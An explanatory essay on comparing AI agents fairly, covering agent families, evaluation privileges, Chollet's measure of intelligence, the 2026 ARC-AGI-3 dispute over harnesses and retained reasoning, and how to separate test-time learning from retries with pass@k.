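# Comparing different kinds of AI agents fairly: test-time learning, pretraining, hand-written rules and inference cost

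## Four kinds of agent and the advantages each brings to a test

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions, and then has to deal with the results. Examples include programs that play video games, control the heating in an office block or repair software faults. Researchers compare agents by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and usually publish a table with one score per agent.

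Such a table is easy to read when every agent in it was developed in the same way. If two teams train similar networks on the same game for the same number of steps, a gap between their scores probably reflects a difference in method. In many recent tables, though, one row may hold a network trained on the game for millions of steps, the next a commercial language model that had never been exposed to the game before the test, and the one after that a program whose author already knew how to win and coded the strategy by hand. Each agent gets a percentage score on the same levels, but whether those scores are comparable depends on what each agent had before and during the test.

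Most of the agents in such tables belong to one of four *agent families*, groups of agents built in the same way: reinforcement learning, meta-learning, prompted language models, and symbolic programs, the usual name for hand-written programs.

### The vocabulary of acting

The shared terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes a loop between an agent and its *environment*, the world it operates in, such as a game, a simulated building or a web browser. At each step the agent observes as much of the environment's state as it can and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that grades that state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it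 observes. A neural network's policy is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a hand-coded program's policy is the code itself. The aim is a high total reward over the whole run, usually calculated as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An *attempt* is one run at a task from start to finish. Reinforcement-learning papers call it an episode. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a study of automatic heating and cooling, defines an episode as a complete sequence of interactions from an initial state to a terminal one. The definition matters because an agent on its fifth attempt at a level may have information about that level that no agent could have on its first.

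van Duijn and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that use feedback to adapt their policy. People who run benchmarks are looser, and will enter a frozen network or a fixed script as an agent too. The looser usage causes much of the trouble, because it puts things that learn during the test and things that cannot in the same column.

### How each family comes to act well

A reinforcement-learning agent typically starts with a policy that acts roughly at random. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and this takes many steps. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tests several families of agent on the same 37 grid-world tasks, each at four difficulty levels. Its reinforcement-learning entry used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train a separate network for each combination of task and difficulty. The 148 networks trained for 2 million steps each,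 or 296 million steps in all.

These networks also had some human help. Berseth gave the main PPO agent dense rewards, which are extra signals of progress during an attempt that somebody has to design. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a strong reference program, PPO scored 0.226 with dense rewards and 0.074 with a reward only at the end of each attempt, both after 500,000 steps per network. So an agent "trained from scratch" can still depend on a fair amount of human knowledge about the task. Evaluators usually freeze the weights after training, so the agent is no better on its tenth attempt than on its first.

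Meta-learning trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly, and any skill it gains at a particular task is incidental. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one task, sometimes over several attempts. The outer loop draws tasks from a training collection, runs the inner loop on each, and adjusts the learning procedure so that it produces better policies. If training rewarded the agent for its total over five attempts, it may do best to spend the first one exploring, even if it scores poorly on that attempt. The range of new tasks it can learn quickly depends heavily on which tasks the builders put in the collection.

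A prompted language model did most of its learning before the test. A company trained a large network on a very large amount of text, and the evaluator describes the situation to this pretrained model in words. The model only turns text into text and keeps nothing between calls, so it needs a *harness*, the software around it that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions. Some authors call this a "scaffold". Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The model inside is the *underlying model*, and any score measures the two together. Berseth ran one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the same weights in two simple harnesses that showed it the same grid. One prompted it for an action immediately, and it scored 0.023. The other prompted it to reason briefly first, and it scored 0.228.

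A language model can also improve during the test with its weights fixed, because the harness can put a record of earlier attempts into its context, the text the model reads before each move. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. The agent is told that a hidden number lies between 1 and 1,000, but not that the number is always either 137 or 793. In the first game it keeps halving the range and needs nine turns. By the tenth game it has had the chance to notice the repetition, and it finds the number in one turn. This is *test-time learning*, improvement during the test itself, whether through changed weights or through memory, notes or context. But when Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models sometimes missed even simple patterns across games, or spotted a pattern but failed to act on it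 reliably.

In the symbolic family, a person does the learning. The programmer studies the task and writes *hand-crafted heuristics*, which are rules or routines based on that study, such as fetching the key before trying the door or exploring the nearest dark room first. Often a search procedure then tries thousands of combinations of these pieces. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of an early ARC contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the private test puzzles by brute-force search over a library of hand-crafted operations, and most ARC solvers followed that style for the next three years.

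Some agents combine features of more than one family, so a family label is a decent first guess about what an agent brought to the test, but it doesn't replace checking each one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies meta-learning to a language model, training it over several attempts per task so that it later adapts within its context. With the same training budget, the model gained more from extra attempts than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The overall leader on Agentick, scoring 0.447, is Qwen3.5-4B further trained on 250,000 example moves from Berseth's hand-coded reference programs, so a good part of its skill came from hand-written code.

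### Where the cost falls

The four kinds of agent acquire competence at different stages. Nearly all the resources for a symbolic program go into design, as programmers' hours. For a reinforcement-learning agent, they go into training. Meta-learning usually needs still more training, followed by a few attempts at each new task before the benefit appears. With a prompted language model, the evaluator uses resources almost entirely at inference, while the model runs.

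Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argued for considering this whole life cycle. They listed the resources that go into a system, including data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, computation, human effort and calendar time. They wrote the total cost as C + ΣCʲ, where C is the one-time cost of conceiving and producing the system and Cʲ is the cost of its j-th use. C makes up most of the total when the system is used only a few times, but the cost per use dominates when it is used many times. They also reviewed published results for agents that play Atari video games and found that researchers systematically reported only data, computation and performance.

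AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, used some constructed knowledge of the games it played. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that this knowledge needs no further work for one more match, but that adapting the system to another game may take real work. This applies even more to a program that consists almost entirely of such knowledge.

A pretrained model costs nothing to train only from the evaluator's point of view. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting everything a developer spends leading up to the final system. Its example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. An evaluator who downloads a model or pays for it by the call benefits from all such spending without seeing it on the bill.

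The final scores alone don't show the resources that went into each agent or the advantages those resources gave it. The general term for these advantages is *evaluation privilege*, which means any knowledge, access, practice or computing that one agent has in a test and another may lack. Examples include two million practice steps, having read a walkthrough of the game during pretraining, having a programmer who played the game for a week, and getting five attempts when a rival gets one.

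"Privilege" is a neutral term here. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues remark that the line between acceptable inputs and cheating, whether through too much data or too much built-in knowledge, seems subjective, and suggest that it depends mostly on what the resource costs. That seems about right, though it also depends on what the test is meant to find out. A privilege can make a comparison misleading when nobody declares it. Berseth declares that the off-the-shelf language models had no training on Agentick's tasks, PPO learned by interacting with them, and the fine-tuned model had the reference programs' moves to copy. Berseth also says that the comparison does not match the agents for computing, supervision or form of observation. These disclosures help readers interpret the finding that different agents led in different categories of task.

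### Skill relative to priors and experience

The best-known attempt to build such corrections into the definition of what a test measures is François Chollet's. In a 2019 paper Chollet, an AI researcher who created ARC, argued that skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill. With enough training data, or enough built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any score at chess or Go and be useless at everything else. Chollet proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training, and gives more weight to more valuable skills. At its core is a ratio:

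generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors are* the task-relevant information a system has before it starts learning. *Experience* is the task-relevant information it takes in while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is high when a solution that was good enough for the training situations falls well short of what the test situations require. If two agents reach the same skill level, the one with weaker priors and less experience rates higher.

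Chollet defines all of these in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. No procedure can compute that length in general, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a ranking of the four agents. It is more useful as a list of things to ask about each agent. A symbolic program has large priors, and a reinforcement-learning agent has a lot of experience. Pretraining can count as either priors or experience, depending on whether the system is taken to start as a blank network or as the finished model that the evaluator rents, but it belongs in the denominator either way.

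Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. Handling the second kind is called *developer-aware generalization*. The distinction matters most for hand-written code. Every level is new to a program that plays a dungeon game, but its programmer may have foreseen every trap in the game. If so, the way the program handles those traps reflects the programmer's foresight.

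The same problem is harder to check in language models, because what prepares them for a task may be their training text rather than a developer who can be asked what they anticipated. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A test of generalization in Chollet's stricter sense therefore needs a *held-out set* of tasks, kept both from the agent's builders and from its training data.

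*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet's definition proposes. It does grant that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for comparing agents, because one can ask how much knowledge and practice went into a score without settling what intelligence is.

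Applying the idea also requires choosing which resources to count. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games that come without instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation scores agents by how few actions they need in an environment they have not seen. Reasoning steps and tool calls inside the agent do not count as actions. This rule makes comparison with human players straightforward, but it also helps agents that think at length before each move, because the thinking does not lower their score.

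### One benchmark, three rankings

A small example shows how much can turn on these choices. It is invented, figures included, and nobody has run this benchmark.

The benchmark has 100 dungeon levels that neither the agents nor their builders have seen. Each agent makes five attempts at every level, and agents that can learn during the test may use what they learned from earlier attempts at the same level. Each score is the share of levels the agent solves on a given attempt, so a level solved on the second attempt but failed on the fifth does not count towards the fifth-attempt score. In the last column, the rules of the game were changed after the builders finished their work.

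| Agent (invented) | Cost to prepare | Cost per attempt | First attempt | Fifth attempt | Fifth attempt, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: reinforcement learning, frozen at test | $2,000 of training | $0.001 | 55% | 55% | 15% |
| M: meta-learning | $6,000 of training | $0.01 | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| L: prompted language model | nothing to the evaluator | $4 | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| S: symbolic program | 150 programmer hours at $80 | almost nothing | 72% | 72% | 20% |

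On the first attempt, the order is S, L, R, M. The hand-written program wins, and the $6,000 spent on the meta-learning agent looks wasted.

By the fifth attempt, the ranking from best to worst is L, S, M, R. L leads S by three levels in a hundred, a gap that chance could easily produce. M has climbed from 40% to 70% and is now just behind them. R has dropped from third to last, although its score has not changed.

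Under the changed rules the order is L, M, S, R. S drops by 52 points because the programmer's 150 hours went into the original game, and R drops by 40 because its practice was also on that game. M and L lose 25 points each. L's pretraining may have included descriptions of games that work like the altered one, in which case some of its 50% would be recall, so the table cannot establish that L adapts best.

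Ranking the agents by the cost columns would give different orders again. L costs the least to prepare and by far the most to run, while S is the reverse.

The agents are the same in the first and second rankings except for how many attempts they have had. A studio that needs a solver for one game with settled rules has good reason to go by the first-attempt column and commission S. A researcher who studies adaptation would probably care most about M, which leads none of the three rankings but improves by thirty points between its first and fifth attempts, three times as much as L.

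## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

The studio and the researcher can correctly prefer different agents from the same invented dungeon table because they want to know different things. An evaluator has to decide what the score is meant to describe before running anything, because that determines which conditions must be equal across agents and which can differ. The score might describe an underlying model, a whole deployed system, or a method of learning.

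### Model, system or method

Someone who wants to know which of two underlying language models is better at unfamiliar games would naturally run both in one harness, with the same instructions, tools, tasks and limit on actions, so that only the models differ. But each score still depends on both the model and the harness. Berseth's small Qwen model did far better in one simple harness than in another, so a different common harness might rank the models differently.

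A company choosing an agent to process its invoices needs to compare whole products, because it will only ever use the model as part of one. Each supplier should therefore bring the harness it sells, and forcing them all to use a common one would spoil the test. Every supplier must have the same tasks, standard of success, access to the company's files and spending limit. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether the better system won because of its weights, its memory software or its search tool, though the buyer may not care.

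Comparing learning methods is the most demanding of the three. To test whether meta-learning beats ordinary reinforcement learning, an evaluator has to keep the starting network, the training tasks, the computing budget and the amount of human help the same, and change only the learning procedure. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* did part of this by giving two training procedures the same budget.

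Public leaderboards rarely isolate the effect of how a system learns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters, at 2.0% on the second edition of the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 at 95.0% on the same edition. GPT-6 is far better at these puzzles, but the gap is almost no evidence about which way of learning is better, because OpenAI's model had vastly more training data and money behind it.

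Contests with common rules do better, though they still compare finished entries. In a month-long preview contest in 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation scored entrants on three hidden games. A network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen came first with 12.58%, and a program that mapped the screens it had visited came second with 6.71%. Both played the same games, but each team made dozens of its own design choices, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats mapping in general. The foundation's later contests on Kaggle also impose strict computing limits, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A small open language model that plays by writing and running Python won the first milestone prize of 2026, ARC Prize reports. That is a good result for a system that uses so little computing power, but it doesn't show how much came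 from the model and how much from the Python tool.

Whether an advantage is unfair depends on what the comparison is meant to show, so a complaint about unfairness is incomplete without that information. The studio wants to pay for a programmer's week of studying the dungeon game, but that preparation would invalidate a test of adaptation. A supplier's own memory software should be included in a test of whole systems, though it makes the underlying models harder to compare. Pretraining is part of what a buyer gets, but it may be the largest confounding factor in a comparison of methods.

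Replaying stored solutions spoils almost any test, but only because hardly anyone wants to know whether a program can repeat them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two leaderboards

A public disagreement over ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 was about this choice, and it produced unusually good data. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) set up a small game studio to build the benchmark's 135 games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell, though a game may use only some of them. Nothing moves until the player acts.

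The games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with human players.

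Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set. ARC Prize keeps another 55, the semi-private set, for testing commercial models. These tests send the games to each provider's computers through its API, so there is some risk of a leak. The last 55 games are fully private and reserved for the contest.

When the benchmark came out in spring 2026, the best commercial models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize announced two leaderboards. The official one was for general-purpose models, and its stated purpose was to help the public judge how close they are to human-level general intelligence. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize described this as using no harness, although the setup did have one in the broad sense, which carried the model's replies from one turn to the next.

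ARC Prize kept other harnesses out because a harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the games, and a high score would then partly measure that knowledge. One harness took the model Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize wanted something closer to its human tests, in which people started without a briefing, strategies or tools. It also expected the best general ideas to end up inside the models. Its example was step-by-step prompting, which began as software outside the model and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

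The community leaderboard was for everything else. Builders report their own scores on the public games, and ARC Prize does not verify them by default. The entries are whole systems. ARC Prize lists Tycho, which can hand planning to a second agent that has a working simulation of the game, at a reported 100% for $2,986. It lists baseline1, which writes a Python model of each game and plans with it, at a reported 99.0% for $400. ARC Prize itself adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, to play the games with memory and code tools, and it scored 5.2% for $2,912. Someone who needs these particular games played can learn a lot from comparing these scores and costs, but the comparison is not a sound way to rank the language models inside the agents.

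The official leaderboard covered models and the community one covered systems. This division worked when an outsider had clearly built the harness, but it worked less well for memory features that a provider builds into its own API. These features contain no knowledge of any puzzle, but they still change what information the model has on each move.

### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored a record 7.8% in the official test. But the result puzzled the company, because the model had already beaten much longer games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its staff found when they reviewed the attempts.

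Models like Sol write private reasoning before they reply, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. On its next move, the model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also cut the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early moves.

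OpenAI ran the games again through its own API with two features switched on. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. *Compaction* summarizes the conversation when it gets too long, whereas the official harness drops the beginning. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, mostly because it no longer had to rediscover the rules on each turn.

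OpenAI describes better play after retaining the reasoning and a further improvement after adding compaction, but it gives no score for either setting alone. The two scores it does give differ in both settings, so nobody can tell how much of the 25-point difference came from each.

The baseline for 38.3% is 13.3%, which Sol scored on the same public games in the official harness, and the ratio is a little under three. The 7.8% on the official leaderboard comes from the semi-private set, which consists of different games. Dividing 38.3% by 7.8% gives almost five, but that ratio reflects the change of games as well as the settings.

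There is also no good way to convert scores between the sets. At launch, the foundation described the public games as easier for both people and machines. ARC Prize now describes the public set as harder in its *Official Testing Policy* and expects models to score higher on the semi-private games, but Sol scored lower on them.

Press coverage had the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The first figure is OpenAI's own, from the public games with its two settings on. The second is a verified score on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that a short testing window left time for only one level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. Because the games and the harness differed as well as the model, the two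 scores can't establish which model is better.

The public set was good enough for OpenAI's purpose because the company was comparing a model with itself. If Sol had been trained on some of those games, that would have been true for both runs, so the difference between them would still mostly reflect the harness. The 38.3% alone is much weaker evidence of how well Sol handles games that are new to it.

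### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize itself ran a similar comparison on the semi-private games with OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, names the two conditions.

The *Standard harness* is the same minimal interface for every provider's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game and carries forward any notes the model writes in its visible replies. If the model doesn't write something down, it may have to work it out again. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features the provider designed for its own model. For Astra, these features compact long conversations and keep the model's reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize can't read.

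Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, for about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter it was 99.9%, for about $19,000.

Those two runs also differed in reasoning effort. Astra got its best Standard score at the highest setting, "max", and its best Provider Adapter score at a lower setting, "high". A cleaner comparison uses max for both, which gives 62.7% in Standard and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. For this model on these games, what it could carry over from earlier moves mattered far more than the effort setting.

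ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may well be luck. The gap between the harnesses is less likely to be luck, because it appears at all six effort settings and the lowest Provider Adapter score is far above the highest Standard one.

The Provider Adapter improved efficiency as well as the score. ARC Prize found that its runs used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. Overall, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast.

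ARC Prize's test is better evidence than OpenAI's because ARC Prize runs the benchmark and used held-out games. The test still can't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction, since the Provider Adapter switches on both.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra wrote small libraries for particular games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

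### The case for each harness

ARC Prize's argument for the Standard harness is strongest when the aim is to compare providers. If each company manages its model's memory in its own way, a gap between two scores may reflect differences in the summarising software rather than the models themselves. A common interface removes that explanation. It also lets outsiders inspect the notes the model keeps.

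ARC Prize treats the choice of what to write down as part of the ability under test. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That seems reasonable to ask. Astra scored 62.7% by inventing a compact shorthand for objects, positions and unfinished plans, which is an achievement in itself.

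OpenAI replies, in effect, that treating all models the same can handicap some more than others. It trains its models to reason privately and to have that reasoning available later in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A model trained like this performs much worse when a harness discards the reasoning. A model trained to put everything important in its visible replies would lose less, and the resulting gap in performance would look like a difference in intelligence.

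The comparison with human testers helps OpenAI here too. Those testers had no notebook, but nobody wiped their thoughts after each key press.

The common interface may also not have given every provider's models the same features. According to The Decoder, one point of contention was whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older style of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, Anthropic's models could use more features than OpenAI's under the same harness.

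OpenAI has the stronger argument about retained reasoning. At launch, ARC Prize objected to harnesses because designers could write puzzle strategies into them. The only strategies in retained reasoning are those the model worked out for itself while playing, so that objection never really applied to it. But OpenAI's wider recommendation, that people comparing models should rely on tests with these settings, is incomplete because the settings are part of OpenAI's API. An evaluator who also tests models from Anthropic and Google still has to decide which of their features count as equivalent, and has to trust each company's hidden memory without being able to inspect it.

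François Chollet proposed a usable rule in his response, which The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every API customer. He accepted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost clearly.

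ARC Prize settled the issue with the Astra results. It now publishes Standard and Provider Adapter scores as separate, labelled results, and its testing policy explains that the two scores measure different things.

### What each score can support

The main scores in the dispute look like this once the conditions are written next to them.

| Model and effort | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
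| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Standard | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | OpenAI's, with both settings on | public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | Standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

Two rows make a clean comparison when they differ only in the factor being studied. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7% shows how much better Astra is as a model, because both scores come from the same harness and the same set of games. The improvement is eightfold. Comparing Astra's 62.7% without memory to its 98.6% with memory shows the effect of memory.

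The most widely repeated comparison, 7.8% against 99.9%, changes both the model and the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed both scores in one row, along with 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI accurately stated that Astra had run in the company's own harness with two changed settings, and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Few readers would have guessed from this that the harness accounted for more than a third of the points in Astra's score. Constantin notes that The Next Web, which published the correction, had carried the 99.9% against 7.8% comparison in its launch coverage.

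Labels also get lost when someone summarizes the results. ARC Prize's results summary has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. By November 2026 the same column also had 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. Readers should check which harness each of those three used before drawing conclusions from their order.

The 62.7% score shows that Astra learns most of these games even when it has to rely on its own visible notes. It doesn't show that the remaining games are beyond Astra, because the same model solved nearly all of them in the other harness. The score also isn't perfectly comparable with every earlier official score. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a 1.5% record, linked to a rewritten default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry context forward. The launch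 prompt had mentioned only that the reply would carry over to the next turn. Because a "standard" condition can change, it needs a version number or a date.

The 99.9% score supports a claim about Astra together with OpenAI's memory features. It falls between a model score and a system score, since it includes the provider's general software but no code tools or puzzle strategies. It is probably the better guide to what a developer using OpenAI's API would get. It doesn't show that Astra is better than a rival model tested without its own memory features. ARC Prize also declined to treat it as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

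Neither score is evidence about a method of learning. Astra and its rivals differ in size, training data, training procedure and cost, and the companies don't publish enough to adjust for these differences. The format of the games has also been public since the preview in July 2025, so some models may have been trained on similar games, and a shared harness doesn't correct for that.

### A short decision guide

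It helps to write the question down in one sentence before the first run and to name the person who will use the answer. Once the results are in, it's too easy to choose a question that makes the preferred agent look best. The Provider Adapter represents the middle case, shown in the second row below.

| Question | What must be equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which underlying model does better in the same surroundings? | Tasks, harness, prompt, tools, number of attempts, limit on actions | The model |
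| How well does each model do with its provider's general features? | Tasks, tools, number of attempts, limit on actions, and a ban on features made for the test | The model and its provider's memory features |
| Which deployed system should someone use? | Tasks, standard of success, access to the environment, spending limit | Model, harness, tools and hand-written rules |
| Which method of learning works better? | Starting network, training data and tasks, computing budget, human help, harness, test conditions | The learning procedure |

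Comparisons across agent families usually belong in the third row, even if their titles suggest otherwise. A frozen network, a rented language model and a hand-written program share no starting network or training data, and a harness built for one may not work with another. An evaluator can still learn which of them does the job and at what price. To learn anything about why one of them won, the evaluator has to run further tests that change one privilege at a time, as ARC Prize did when it ran Astra in a second harness.

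## Counting what an agent may learn during the test

An evaluator can usually allow or remove practice during the test without rebuilding the agent. In the invented dungeon table, practice lifted the meta-learning agent from last place to third. But "five attempts each" doesn't fully describe the practice allowed, because during those attempts one agent may retrain its weights, another may reread a full record of its failures, and another may start afresh each time until it succeeds by luck.

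### Four ways of learning

During the test, an agent can change its weights, keep a raw record of what happened, write itself notes or rules, or use feedback from a failed attempt to guide the next one. Many agents combine several of these.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared updating a model's weights with keeping raw records of its past attempts in its context. The experiments used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks. The tasks were in four groups, each with a shared environment, such as one software project with many bug reports, so what the agent learned on one task might help with the next. With no learning, the model's average success rate was 28.8%. With complete records in its context, the best version reached 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which adjusted a small set of extra weights after each batch of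 attempts, raised that to 51.6%.

Their scoring order is worth copying. Each task's score came from the agent's first batch of attempts, before it had learned anything from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. They also ran five random task orders, since an agent may do better if an informative task comes early. But it is hard to tell from the percentages how much the agent practiced. Each batch contained 16 parallel attempts, and the protocol allows further unscored batches on the same task. A rival with one attempt per task would have far less to learn from.

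Because of the records, the model looked things up less often, but it also tended to skip inspecting and checking the task in front of it. Reinforcement learning restored some of that checking.

Written notes take up less room than raw records. In Reflexion, a widely used method, a model reviews each finished attempt and writes lessons for the next. The model that writes the notes can be different from the one that acts. In *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash played text adventures, and GPT-5 rewrote Gemini-3-Flash's instructions between attempts. *Meta-TTL* used GPT-5 for every method that needed such a helper, which kept the comparison fair. Listing the agent only as "Gemini-3-Flash" would leave out a strong second model.

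Notes might also help for reasons unrelated to experience, since planning can improve play by itself. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* by having models write a strategy from the rules alone. In the game Twenty Questions, these strategies made all three models worse, while strategies based on five rounds of play made all three slightly better. The improvement therefore probably came from the experience.

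Agents with the same number of attempts can still get different feedback, which gives them unequal chances to learn. Mittal and colleagues treat feedback as a separate setting: the agent either finds out only whether it succeeded or gets the right answer even after it fails. In their guessing game, where the same two numbers keep coming up, an agent that never guesses the number can still learn it from the second kind of feedback.

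Whether an agent's memory carries over between tasks also matters. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) separates retries within a task from learning across tasks. In that study, Reflexion carried no lessons from one task to the next, so its first attempt at each task was no different from the plain model's. Any benefit could appear only in a success rate that included retries.

| Form of learning | What it needs | What to report |
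|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Access to the weights, a training signal, computing time between attempts | Number of updates, practice attempts behind each one, tasks used for training, when the weights return to their starting values |
| Raw history in context | A harness that stores attempts, a context long enough to hold them | How much history the agent sees, what the harness drops when space runs out |
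| Written notes or rules | A model to write them | Which model writes them, what it reads, whether it uses failures as well as successes |
| Retries guided by feedback | Resets, some signal of failure | Maximum attempts, stopping rule, exact feedback |

For all four forms, readers also need to know the *interaction budget*, the number of actions, attempts and resets that the rules allow an agent in the test environment. A reset returns the environment to its starting state. Without one, a second attempt may begin with the job partly done, and the agent will seem to have learned. Lou and colleagues reset the environment after every attempt to prevent this. The evaluator should also state whether memory survives from one task to the next, and whether the agent trained on the test tasks, even without their answers.

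### Separating learning from retrying

Benchmarks often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so that nothing carries over from one to the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Its success rate can therefore rise from 30% to 83% without any learning.

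The table compares this agent with an invented one that does learn. The learner's success rate starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points per attempt.

| Attempt | No learning: success on this attempt | No learning: solved by now | Learner: success on this attempt | Learner: solved by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 30% | 50% |
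| 4 | 30% | 76% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 50% | 85% |

After five attempts, pass@k is nearly the same for both agents. But the success rate on the fifth attempt is 30% for the first agent and 50% for the second, and only the second agent's rate has risen. The success rate on the k-th attempt is therefore better evidence of learning than pass@k, and a learning curve that plots this rate for every attempt is better still.

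Pass@k is still a sensible measure for some purposes. If a company can check each answer automatically, as it can when software has good tests, it may only care whether one of five tries works.

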